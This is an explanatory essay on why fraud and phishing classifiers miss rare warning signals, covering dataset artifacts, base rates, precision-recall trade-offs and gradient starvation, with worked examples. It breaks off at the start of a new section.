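# Shortcut learning and missed rare signals in fraud and phishing classifiers

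## How fraud and phishing filters decide, and what it means to miss a rare signal

A fraud or phishing filter is a program that estimates how likely each incoming payment, web address or email is to be harmful. Phishing means posing as a trusted party to obtain passwords, card details or money. Banks, card networks and email providers use these filters because there are far too many items for people to check by hand. Most are classifiers, which means a training procedure derives their decision rule from past items that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

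The resulting rule tends to rely heavily on a few properties that separate the two groups well, which is mostly why filters work. But an attack that lacks those properties can pass even when it carries some other genuine sign of harm, if that sign was uncommon in the training data. Overall accuracy stays high, so the people who run the filter may not notice. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether it is a fault.

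### What a filter receives

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of each item. Das, Baki and colleagues (2019), in *SOK*, a survey of roughly 300 papers on phishing, sort the features of a web address (URL) into four groups. Two come from the address itself. One describes its text, such as its length and its number of dots and digits, and the other covers signs of disguise, such as link shorteners. The other two groups come from outside the address. They are data about the host, including the age of the domain, and records from WHOIS, the public register that gives a domain's registration date. Das and colleagues class WHOIS lookups as slow, at more than a second each, which is awkward for a filter that has to answer before a page opens.

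Emails give filters more information to use. *MeAJOR Corpus*, a 2025 paper presenting a dataset of phishing emails, lists six sources of features: the body text, embedded links, attachments, headers, the HTML page code and the reputation of the domains involved. It gives a mismatched "From" header as an example of a technical anomaly, while social tricks appear in the body text.

A payment filter uses data such as the amount, the merchant, the device and the account's history. *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the filter at Stripe, a large payment processor, reports that the filter examines more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds. These include whether the cardholder's name matches the email address and how many cards have appeared at the same IP address. A high card count may mean that someone is testing stolen cards, but it can also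 have an innocent cause.

Training cannot recover a signal that the features leave out. For example, an email filter that receives nothing about the bank account on earlier invoices cannot detect that the account has changed. The harder case, and the one discussed here, is a filter that receives the relevant information but gives it no weight.

### From features to a score

The simplest classifier in common use is a linear model called logistic regression. It multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

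score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training sets the weights. Suppose b is −7 and one feature has a weight of 8. An item with only that feature scores 0.73, and an item with no features scores about 0.001. A feature with a weight of zero doesn't affect the score, even if it would alarm a human reader.

Other models produce the same kind of score in more complex ways. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums, which lets them combine features in ways no engineer specified. Language models are neural networks trained on large bodies of text, and they can classify an email directly from its wording.

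Stripe has used several of these in turn. It began with logistic regression, later combined boosted trees with a neural network, and in mid-2022 moved to a neural network alone. Stripe found that removing the trees without other changes would have cut the share of fraud caught by 1.5%, so its engineers redesigned the network first.

### From a score to an action

A filter acts on a score only after someone chooses a threshold, the level above which the system blocks an item or sends it for review. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a scale from 0 to 99. By default, a payment scoring 75 or above counts as high risk and the system blocks it. One scoring 65 to 74 counts as elevated risk, and the system lets it through unless the merchant has arranged for a person to review it.

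Microsoft's email filter similarly sorts suspected phishing into four bands of confidence and applies harsher actions to the higher bands. Administrators can choose among four settings, and the strictest treats even low-confidence verdicts as near certain. Microsoft warns that each stricter setting also catches more legitimate mail. Depending on the type of detection, the filter may send a suspect message to the junk folder, quarantine it or delete it outright.

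In card fraud, a score above the threshold usually leads to human review. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes how the score raises an alert, an analyst investigates it, and the finding goes back into the system as a new rule or as training data. Analysts already face more alerts than they can comfortably handle. The number they can examine in a given time is the alert budget, and it limits how low anyone can set the threshold.

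### Recall, precision and base rate

Three quantities describe how well this arrangement works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are harmful.

In an invented example, a company's email filter receives a million emails, of which 1,000 are phishing. Signal A, a link to a newly registered domain, appears in 900 of the phishing emails. Signal B, a change to a supplier's bank details in an otherwise normal email thread, appears in 10 of them, or 1%. The example is a worst case, in which none of those 10 also has signal A.

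| Kind of email | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing with signal A | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Phishing with signal B only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Phishing with neither signal | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| **All phishing** | **900** | **100** | **1,000** |
| Legitimate | 600 | 998,400 | 999,000 |

The base rate is 0.1%. Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. Accuracy, the share of all emails that the filter classifies correctly, is 99.93%, only slightly higher than the 99.9% that a filter would score if it flagged nothing.

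High precision is hard to achieve when attacks are rare. Das and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate where 10% of items are attacks. Out of 1,000 items, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 90 of the 900 harmless items, so only half of its alerts are real. Actual base rates are usually far lower. They cite a large company that handles millions of emails a day, of which perhaps tens or hundreds are attacks.

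Stripe puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and says its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds, and the filter would block about 1,000 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, its precision would be only about 50%.

Moving the threshold to catch more harmful items tends to lower precision. Stripe gave typical ranges for its tools in guidance for card issuers that it has since deprecated. The tools caught 25–30% of fraud by transaction volume at 10–15% precision when tuned to prevent fraud, and 10–15% at 25–30% precision when tuned to approve more payments. A filter in commercial use may therefore miss most fraud even at its most aggressive recommended setting, so a miss alone is not evidence of a blind spot. A blind spot is a recognisable kind of harmful item that the filter misses much more often than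 harmful items in general. In the example, emails with only signal B are a blind spot because the filter catches none of them, although it catches 90% of phishing overall.

### Why the overall figure hardly moves

Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each kind of attack. If q is the share of harmful items with signal B only, then

overall recall = (1 − q) × recall on the rest + q × recall on B-only items.

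Here q is 0.01, so the largest possible improvement on those items, from zero to 100% recall, would raise overall recall only from 90% to 91%. If some of the emails with signal B also carried signal A, the effect would be even smaller.

The harm may be much larger than one point suggests, because some attacks cost far more than others. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies internet crime complaints, records 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with losses of $215.8 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. It records only 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, the category that would normally include a diverted supplier payment, but their losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. If those averages applied to the example and every attack succeeded, the 10 emails with signal B would account for slightly over half of the total loss.

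This comparison is rough, because complaints are not emails and people who lose a lot of money are presumably more likely to report it. But the gap is about a hundredfold, and reporting bias would have to be very large to account for it.

Human review does not automatically catch what the threshold lets through either. Shuster and colleagues built language-model agents to investigate borderline card transactions, where the detection model was least certain. After 1,500 extra investigations, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had risen by more than 8%. But this approach would miss an email whose only warning sign has a weight of zero, because the email scores the same as the supplier's ordinary correspondence and so is not borderline. A reviewer would find it only by another route, such as a random sample. Shuster and colleagues say card-fraud teams routinely check such a sample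 regardless of score.

### Two faults that look alike

Failures of this sort are often called "shortcut learning". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they used it to group failures that different fields had studied under different names. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images is in the top right or bottom left, and every moon is in the top left or bottom right, so the network learns position and ignores shape. It passes any test that keeps this arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes move.

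In fraud and phishing, the term covers two faults that are worth keeping apart.

One shortcut is to rely on an artifact, a pattern that comes from how researchers collected or labelled the data, not from phishing itself. Das and colleagues found an example. Many researchers took their legitimate examples from Alexa.com, which listed bare domain names, and their phishing examples from sources that listed complete URLs. A classifier can separate the two by checking whether anything follows the domain name. This rule will work well in the laboratory but fail on real traffic, where legitimate addresses have paths too.

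The other fault is neglect of a rare signal. In the example, signal A is a real mark of most phishing, not an accident of data collection, and it remains one after deployment, so the filter is right to use it. But signal B is also genuine, and the filter relies on A so completely that it ignores B. Geirhos and colleagues describe something close to this in image recognition, where networks judge objects by their surface texture and largely ignore their shape. Texture is a real attribute of an object, but the networks treat it as if it alone defined the object. Geirhos and colleagues also point to a parallel in animal learning, where an animal that has linked a flash of light with food sometimes fails to learn a new cue that predicts the food equally well.

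A classifier can neglect a rare signal even when the data contain no false correlations. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way a frequent feature can slow the learning of a rarer one, and it assumes that both features are fully informative.

The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies and symptoms. Removing an artifact loses no useful information, but removing signal A from the example would risk missing most of the 870 phishing emails that the filter now catches, for the sake of 10 that it now misses. An artifact tends to cause a broad drop in performance when the filter is used on data from a new source, whereas a filter that neglects B can perform well for years because its weakness shows only on attacks that lack A. *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*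 (2026) notes this kind of gap in real URL classifiers, which perform strongly but remain vulnerable to attacks that use compromised legitimate addresses.

B may still not deserve a large weight, because real suppliers also change banks. Suppose that 40 legitimate emails in the million also announce a new payee account, and that the filter currently lets all of them through. An email with signal B and without signal A would then have a 20% chance of being phishing, which is 200 times the base rate but well below the filter's current precision of 60%. Flagging all 50 such emails would catch 10 more attacks but also raise 40 more false alarms, and overall precision would fall from 60% to just under 59%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the losses and how busy the reviewers are, but giving B a weight of zero discards information that the filter already has.

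There are four competing explanations for why a filter relies on A and misses B. The first is that the training data may contain too few examples of B, or artifacts that make B unnecessary. The second is that the learning objective provides little incentive to learn B once A has reduced the average error. The third is that attackers change their methods after the filter is deployed, and the true outcome becomes known only for some items, depending on what the filter decided. The fourth is that usually nothing has gone wrong, because a filter does best by relying on its strong features when the base rate is low and the alert budget is limited.

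## The view that the training data is at fault

Classifiers are trained to separate examples labelled harmful from examples labelled harmless. If the two groups also differ in a way unrelated to harm, a classifier will learn that difference as readily as a real sign of attack. It may learn it more readily, because an accident of how the data was collected can affect nearly every example in a group, while most real signs appear in only some attacks. On this view, a classifier that ignores a rare signal has usually learned an easier distinction from its training data, and the remedy is better data.

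The view has the most support in phishing research, where harmful and harmless examples rarely come from the same source. For privacy reasons, companies seldom publish their employees' inboxes or their users' browsing data, so researchers collect the two kinds of examples separately and combine them.

### How joining two sources creates an artifact

The artifact that Das and colleagues found in web addresses, where the harmless examples lack paths, comes from how researchers build the datasets. They download the phishing half from a feed of reported pages, such as PhishTank or OpenPhish, and take the harmless half from a ranking of popular websites. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) gives the example of Netflix, whose home page is in the ranking but whose login page is not.

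Address length then also separates the two halves of the dataset, and training gives it a large weight. Test items held back from the same joined dataset share this pattern, so testing on them cannot reveal the filter's reliance on length. On real traffic, the filter wrongly flags ordinary login pages and gives too low a score to any phishing page with a short address.

Some researchers correct for this by collecting inner pages from popular sites. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (2020) built a public benchmark of 11,430 addresses, taking up to 12 from each of 500 top domains and adding others from a search engine. This supplies the missing paths, but many of the harmless pages still belong to well-known sites. A classifier can then separate harmless pages from phishing pages using any feature that tracks popularity, and a small plumbing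 firm's website will look more like phishing than it should.

What counts as "harmless" also varies between datasets. *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (2024) uses three datasets. The harmless addresses in the first come from a crawl of popular domains, in the second from the top search results for a chosen list of words, and in the third from 1,850 popular domains with 25 addresses each. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) still combines separate sources in one of its tests, which covers 6,000 websites, half from a popularity ranking and half from a phishing feed.

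In email datasets, the giveaway is often age. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti et al., 2025) examined 100 papers on phishing email and found that most relied on some of the same eight datasets. These are mostly in English, often mix phishing with ordinary spam, and consist largely of emails from before 2010. One dataset that researchers still use includes an email offering a free Pentium PC.

The legitimate mail in phishing datasets often comes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. *AURA* (September 2026) tests an email filter on real phishing from 2015 to 2025 combined with Enron's office mail. The filter achieves an F1 score of 0.95, but a filter could also do well on this test by recognising the vocabulary of an American office around 2000, and the score cannot show how much this contributed.

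Repeated items make such problems harder to notice, because a classifier can score well by memorising items that have copies or near-copies in both the training and test data. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) rejected one public dataset because 47.6% of its rows were exact duplicates. *CyberCane* (2026) examined DataPhish 2025, an email dataset that includes rewrites by language models. After a random split, 96% of the test emails came from the same original as some training email. About two-thirds of the phishing emails in the test set belonged to groups that nearly duplicated material from an older collection, so even a new dataset may contain mostly old attacks.

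### An app store as a sign of safety

Arp, Quiring and colleagues tried to measure how common these problems are in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), an updated version of a 2022 paper. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences over the previous decade, assigning two reviewers to each. They found sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem well enough, in 60% of the papers, and spurious correlations, their term for artifacts that a classifier can use as shortcuts, in 20%.

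The 20% figure is probably too low, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and often could not judge whether a classifier relied on artifacts if the paper did not try to explain the classifier's decisions. But Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples from many areas of security, so the percentages are not precise estimates for phishing research.

Arp and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how much the flaws matter, including one on malicious Android apps. For that experiment, they started with AndroZoo, a public archive of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of the harmless apps in the archive come from Google Play, Google's official store, while most of the malicious ones come from Chinese app markets.

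They built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained linear classifiers on each dataset, using two feature sets from earlier research, Drebin and Opseqs.

| Features and measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
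| Drebin: accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Drebin: precision | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Drebin: recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs: accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Opseqs: precision | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Opseqs: recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With the Drebin features, the share of malware that the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. Arp and colleagues found that the web address of the Google Play store was among the five most important features for classifying an app as harmless. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise where an app came from.

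The drop in recall may have another cause. Google screens the apps in its store, so malware that gets through may be harder to detect whatever data the classifier learned from. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the loss of the artifact. But screening would not explain why the store's address carried so much weight, and that finding is the better evidence that the training data is at fault.

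### Six collections of email

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, looked for the same problem in phishing email. They posted a preprint in May 2026 and have since published the paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. They used six public email collections: CEAS_08, Enron, Ling, Nazario, Nigerian Fraud and SpamAssassin. Their classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, worked from the words in each email.

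The main method was cross-dataset testing, which means training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. When Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan trained on a single corpus, F1 scores varied widely with the choice of training and test corpora. Scores were steadier when they trained on five corpora and tested on the sixth, ranging from 0.82 to 0.90 for logistic regression and from 0.76 to 0.89 for the support vector machine. A plausible reason is that a quirk of one corpus is less useful for telling phishing from legitimate mail when the training data includes four others.

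They also trained the two models to identify which of the six corpora an email came from. Logistic regression was right 97.2% of the time and the support vector machine 98.1%, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

This does not by itself prove that the phishing classifiers rely on the source. Enron's business mail and a collection of Nigerian fraud letters cover different subjects, so any competent text classifier should be able to tell them apart. The danger arises when the source also reveals the label. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) lists the Nazario corpus and a collection of mainly Nigerian-style fraud emails as containing only phishing. In a pooled dataset, a classifier that recognises the style of the Nazario corpus can therefore label an email as phishing without using what the email asks the reader to do.

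Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan checked whether the classifiers did something like this by inspecting the most important words and then masking suspicious groups of them. They concluded that the models relied partly on corpus markers, dates, domain names, headers and similar features. Some of these are clearly artifacts, since the year on an email is weak evidence of whether it is phishing. Others are harder to classify, because a strange domain or a mismatched sender header is often a warning sign.

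The preprint called this test "artifact masking", and the journal version calls it "feature-sensitivity masking". The new name is more accurate. If a classifier does worse without a feature, it depended on it, but the feature may have been good evidence rather than an artifact.

Pajola and colleagues obtained similar results with a wider range of detectors, including language models. The detectors they trained were nearly perfect when tested on the same dataset, but performed worse on different datasets. Performance was also much lower on a new set of 16,616 emails in three languages, which the researchers generated with a language model.

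A filter can do badly on new data while still recognising phishing, so results like these are easy to over-interpret. *CyberCane* reports that when the legitimate mail changed, trained detectors raised false alarms at 9 to 94 times the 1% rate their thresholds were meant to allow. The detectors could still rank emails by suspicion, but the scores of legitimate mail had shifted, so the old thresholds were no longer right. Rewriting the phishing emails with a language model did not reduce recall. These findings support the view that unrepresentative data cause failures, though the failures here were mostly false alarms.

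### Features that change direction

Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) note in a case study using explainable AI that published classifiers for phishing websites often perform very well. However, a strong score on one dataset may not carry over to another.

One possible reason is that the same feature value can suggest phishing in one dataset and a legitimate site in another. In a hypothetical example, a long address suggests phishing in a dataset whose legitimate examples are home pages. It suggests a legitimate site in a dataset whose legitimate examples are deep links within large news sites and whose phishing examples are short-lived domains with short addresses. A classifier trained on one dataset and applied to the other would treat address length as evidence for the wrong class, which is worse than ignoring it.

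Merging two such datasets would not necessarily solve the problem, because the test data would still come from the same sources as the training data. A flexible classifier could recognise the source of each address and apply the rule that works for that source, so a high score would not show that it could cope with a new one.

Classifiers sometimes do well in tests across datasets. Yi, Omotosho and Balogun (2026), in *Phishing URL Detection and Interpretability With Machine Learning*, trained classifiers on one public dataset and tested them on held-out data and three other datasets. Average accuracy was above 94%. This seems to be good evidence that features can transfer.

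But the two features that consistently mattered most were whether Google had indexed the page and the page's rank, both of which tend to favour established sites. The training set is probably the benchmark built partly from the 500 top domains, since both contain 11,430 addresses. Cross-dataset testing can only expose artifacts that the datasets do not share, so if the other datasets also took their harmless addresses from popular sites, a classifier could pass all the tests by measuring popularity. This is an inference, and popularity is also a reasonable clue in practice.

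How much a classifier depends on a few features also varies. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among its features. On one widely used dataset, a few features had a very strong influence, with SHAP values up to about 0.40 in either direction. On a dataset from OpenPhish, the largest values were about 0.20, and the influence was spread more evenly. Heavy reliance on strong features may therefore come partly from the researchers' choice of dataset.

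Tsai, Liow and colleagues (2024), in *Toward More Generalized Malicious URL Detection Models*, used interpretable machine learning to identify biased features in URL data, and argued that such biases occur naturally in real security data. They then used adversarial training to try to stop the model from relying on these features. In the usual form of this technique, one network converts each URL into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict the biased feature from that list. The first network is trained to classify URLs correctly while making the second network fail, so it has to find evidence that does not depend on the bias.

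Tsai and colleagues report better performance on new data for two common types of neural network. But someone has to identify the bias first, and the approach may discard useful information if the feature is partly a genuine signal, as address length may well be.

In the doctoral thesis *Robust Phishing URL Detection Through Deep Learning and Domain Shift Mitigation*, Rashid (2025) also found that leading classifiers perform poorly on URLs unlike their training data. Rashid improved accuracy by adjusting the classifier so that features from the old and new datasets align, a method that doesn't need labels for the new dataset.

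### Phishing pages that were no longer there

Datasets of complete web pages can also contain mislabeled pages. Phishing pages often disappear quickly, and a program that visits one too late may save an error message or a takedown notice instead. The saved page is still labeled "phishing" because the feed listed its address that way.

In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) at the software company OpenText measured how often this happens. They built a new dataset from phishing feeds, the anonymised browsing of more than six million users and search results for heavily targeted brands. Their system opened reported pages in a real browser within minutes. They removed failed downloads first with automatic rules, then by having a person inspect one example from each group of similar pages.

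They applied the same cleaning to two older datasets for comparison. It removed 65.5% of the phishing pages and 35.6% of the harmless ones from a dataset by Aljofey and colleagues, and 43.8% and 14.6% from Crawling2024. Fewer than 1% of the phishing pages in PhreshPhish failed the same check, but that dataset had already been cleaned this way once.

Most of the failed downloads were phishing pages. In the Aljofey dataset, 12,715 of the 27,280 phishing pages (47%) had bad titles, mostly ones such as "404 Not Found", compared with 5,018 of the 32,972 harmless pages (15%). Bad titles were less common in Crawling2024 but more concentrated among phishing pages, appearing on 6,322 of them and only 665 harmless pages.

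A classifier trained on the uncleaned data could therefore learn that an error page means phishing. In Crawling2024, that rule would be right for about 90% of the pages with bad titles. It would be useless in a browser, where error pages are normally harmless and the classifier needs to catch live phishing pages. This is an inference from the counts, not an experimental result, but it would be surprising if a classifier did not learn such an easy pattern.

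Dalton and colleagues then tested four models on pages collected after the training data. They removed test pages that closely resembled training pages and some that were too easy, and they varied the base rate. The table gives precision at 90% recall and average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall in a single score.

| Model | Average precision, 24% base rate | Average precision, 0.05% base rate | Precision at 90% recall, 24% base rate | Precision at 90% recall, 0.05% base rate |
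|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.955 | 0.223 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Small neural network | 0.961 | 0.251 | 90% | 1.6% |
| GTE, a language model fine-tuned on the training pages | 0.978 | 0.605 | 97% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given no training examples | 0.922 | 0.100 | 94% | 3.9% |

At the lower base rate, the linear model raises about 66 false alarms for every phishing page it catches. Detection may be even harder in practice, because *URLTran* (2021) reports that roughly one address in 50,000 in its browsing data is phishing, 25 times lower than the lowest rate in the table.

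It would be a mistake to read this collapse as evidence of shortcuts. Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the share f of harmless pages that the model wrongly flags:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Solving for f with the linear model's figures gives about 3.3% at the higher base rate and 3.0% at the lower one. The model makes nearly the same mistakes in both cases, and precision falls because there are many more harmless pages for each phishing page. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the excellent results in published work to unrealistically high base rates. If they are right, much of the gap between laboratory scores and real performance does not come from what the classifiers learned, and better training data would not close that part of it.

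### Whether payment data have the same problem

Nobody seems to have documented a comparable artifact in a public dataset of payment fraud. This may be partly because few such datasets exist, but there is also reason to expect fewer artifacts in payment data. A bank or payment processor does not need to join two sources, because it can train on its own records, in which frauds and legitimate payments passed through the same system over the same period. Labels can still be wrong, because a bank learns the true outcome of only some payments, but this problem comes more from deployment than from data collection.

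Simulated data carry a greater risk. Arp and colleagues examined a recording of network traffic from a simulated attack on a small group of computers and household devices. All normal activity seemed to stop when the attack began, after 74 minutes. A simple rule based on the number of packets did better than a complex neural-network detector when both had to keep false alarms low. Simulated payments could contain similar giveaways if the simulation generates fraud and ordinary spending by different methods.

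The data view therefore explains poor phishing benchmarks better than it explains missed fraud at a company that trains on its own traffic. An email provider that labels a representative sample of its own mail would also avoid most of the artifacts described above.

### Whether clean data give a rare signal any weight

Removing an artifact can lead a classifier to use evidence it had neglected. Arp and colleagues demonstrated this in another experiment, on programs that identify who wrote a piece of code. The data came from a programming contest in which many entrants pasted their own template into every answer, including parts they never used. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both programs they tried. After they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6–7% below its original level.

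Once the easy pattern was gone, the programs learned real differences in coding style that they had evidently not been using before. This is good support for the data view, but coding style appears throughout a programmer's work, unlike a signal that appears in 1% of attacks.

Cleaning left 9,398 phishing pages in the Aljofey dataset. Suppose that a genuine warning sign like that appears on 94 of them and appeared on none of the deleted pages. Cleaning would then have roughly tripled the sign's share of the phishing pages, from about 0.34% to 1%. That should help, but there would still be only 94 examples. If nearly all of them also carry a strong feature, the classifier can label them correctly without using the sign.

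Collection can also miss rare attacks, before anyone cleans the data. Dalton and colleagues note that phishing pages on hacked legitimate websites are especially likely to disappear early, because the site's owner or hosting company takes them down. These pages also lack some of the usual strong features, such as a newly registered domain. A dataset may therefore contain fewer of them than people encounter, and deleting error pages doesn't restore them. Faster collection would help, as would sampling from the mail and web traffic that a filter actually handles.

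Some attacks would be rare even in a perfect sample. In Dalton and colleagues' data, attackers imitated a few brands far more often than all the others. This imbalance is a real feature of phishing, and a dataset without it would be less accurate. Researchers can create extra examples of rare attacks, and *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) presents synthetic office emails that vary the warning signs while keeping phishing and legitimate messages similar. But researchers have to think of a sign before they can vary it, and they can learn little from a synthetic dataset about how common the sign is in real mail.

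The example of the invented company with a million emails helps test the limits of the data view. Suppose its filter learns from a single stream of correctly labeled mail. The data then contains no artifact to remove, but training could still leave the bank-details signal with a weight of zero.

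## The view that the learning objective is at fault

Training usually adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the average error over all the training examples, and a signal that appears in 1% of attacks can have little effect on that average. On this view, the fault lies in minimising average error (empirical risk minimisation), and better data alone would not fix the problem.

The argument depends not only on rarity but also on gradient starvation, in which a strong feature slows the learning of weaker ones because examples that the filter already classifies correctly contribute less and less to training. The arithmetic of logistic regression shows how this could happen.

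### Why learning slows down

Logistic regression usually learns by minimising the log-loss, which for a harmful item with score p is −log p. Training goes through the data repeatedly and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a harmful item, the change in the weight of feature x is

change in weight = learning rate × (1 − p) × x

The factor 1 − p is how far the score falls short of certainty, and it equals the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the total z. Suppose that all weights start at zero, so every item scores 0.5. A phishing email with both signal A and signal B then gives each weight an upward push of 0.5. But A also appears in many other phishing emails, so its weight grows much faster. Once A has brought the email's total z to 4, the email scores 0.982 and the push falls to about 0.018. The email then adds almost nothing to B's weight,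 even though it still contains B.

That example assumes that A is nearly conclusive, since a score of 0.982 is right only if 98% of the emails with A are phishing. Suppose that 600 legitimate emails in the invented company also contain A. Then 900 of the 1,500 emails with A are phishing, the right score for them is 0.6, and each phishing email keeps pushing with a force of 0.4. When the base rate is low, few single features are close to conclusive. Starvation is therefore more plausible in a filter whose strong features together give near-certain scores than in one that relies on a single good feature.

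### A limit on what a network learns about a rare signal

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper that coined the term, proves a version of this for a neural network with one hidden layer. In its setting, every harmful item has a common feature, a fraction λ of them also have a rare feature, and no harmless item has either. Training stops as soon as the network gives every harmful item a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Its confidence on an item with only the rare feature is then at most

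1 / (1 + exp(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

The proof compares how fast the two features gain influence during training. Items with both features increase the influence of both equally. Items with only the common feature increase that feature's influence alone, and their effect is larger because their scores are lower. The rare feature's contribution to z therefore never exceeds λ times the common feature's contribution.

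If δ is 0.0001, then log((1 − δ)/δ) is about 9.21. A signal found in a tenth of harmful items (λ = 0.1) can contribute at most 0.92 to z, which gives a confidence of 72%. A signal found in a hundredth of them (λ = 0.01) can contribute at most 0.092, which gives 52%. In this model an item with no features gets 50%, so the network has learned almost nothing about the rarer signal, even though that signal is never wrong.

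The theorem needs strong assumptions. Items must resemble others of their own class, in a precise geometric sense, but not items of the other class. The network's initial weights must already respond to the two classes separately, and they must not favour the rare feature. The theorem also requires a fraud signal that never appears in honest items, and hardly any real signal meets that condition.

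The bound does not assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and it has no term for class size. Elsewhere in the paper, a rarer class only takes longer to learn. But the percentages would not apply to a filter with a low base rate, because such a filter gives an item with no features a score close to zero, not 50%. The ratio between what A and B add to the total might still apply. If A adds 8 to a starting total of −7 and B adds a hundredth as much, an email with only B scores 0.099%, compared with 0.091% for an email with neither.

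The same paper reports an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, 12,500 of each. The researchers made the dogs brighter and the cats darker, then trained a standard network on the altered photos. It classified the altered test photos perfectly but got only 43.2% of the unaltered ones right, worse than guessing. The brightness cue was present in every altered photo, so the experiment tests reliance on an artifact and provides little evidence about how rare a signal must be before a network neglects it.

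### Whether longer training would help

The theorem depends on stopping at a set level of confidence, but training a linear classifier for longer may not solve the problem. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a 2018 result by Soudry and colleagues, who showed that if a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, continued training on the log-loss turns its weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that still puts every training item at least a fixed distance on the correct side.

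Suppose that the harmless training items have neither signal, some harmful items have A alone, and others have both A and B. With weights w_A and w_B and a constant b, the requirements are:

- harmless items: b ≤ −1
- harmful items with A alone: b + w_A ≥ 1
- harmful items with both: b + w_A + w_B ≥ 1

Together, the first two lines require w_A to be at least 2. Setting b = −1, w_A = 2 and w_B = 0 satisfies all three lines, and any other value of w_B would only increase the sum of squares. Signal B therefore gets a weight of exactly zero, and more training brings the classifier closer to that result.

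This is probably the best case for blaming the objective, because the data contain evidence about B, which appears in harmful items and never in harmless ones. A method that scores each signal separately, such as naive Bayes, would give B a positive weight. Maximum-margin training gives B no weight because A already separates the harmful items from the harmless ones.

The weights depend on the mix of signals in the training items. If every harmful item had both signals, each signal would get a weight of 1. If even one harmful item had B without A, the classifier would also have to satisfy b + w_B ≥ 1, and B would get a weight of 2, the same as A. One such item would be enough because the maximum-margin solution depends on the hardest items, not on how many there are.

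So a filter trained only on attacks that combine A and B may miss later attacks that use B without A. If the training data also includes attacks with B alone, the filter should, in theory, learn to detect B.

### When the rare signal does appear alone

In the invented company, none of the 10 phishing emails with B has A, so learning B reduces the training loss. Suppose, as before, that 600 legitimate emails contain A and 40 contain B, and that none contains both. No classifier could separate phishing from legitimate emails perfectly using only A and B, so the maximum-margin argument doesn't apply. Logistic regression fitted to the two signals without any restriction would give A a weight of about 9.7 and B a weight of about 7.9. An email with only B would then score 20%, which is its true chance of being phishing.

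Engineers rarely fit a model without any restriction, however. They usually add a penalty on large weights to stop the model from fitting coincidences, so that training minimises

average log-loss + (c/2) × (w_A² + w_B²)

With c set to 0.0001, the weights are about 5.9 for A and 0.1 for B. An email with only B scores less than 0.1%, so the filter has effectively lost the signal. The penalty treats both weights alike, but B can improve the scores of only 10 phishing emails, while A can improve 900. If c were a hundred times smaller, B's weight would rise to about 6.5.

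Stopping training early has a similar effect, because B's weight grows more slowly at first. In both cases the filter misses B because of a setting that someone chose and could change while still training on average loss. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of what looks like a fault in the objective.

### Starvation as a relation between features

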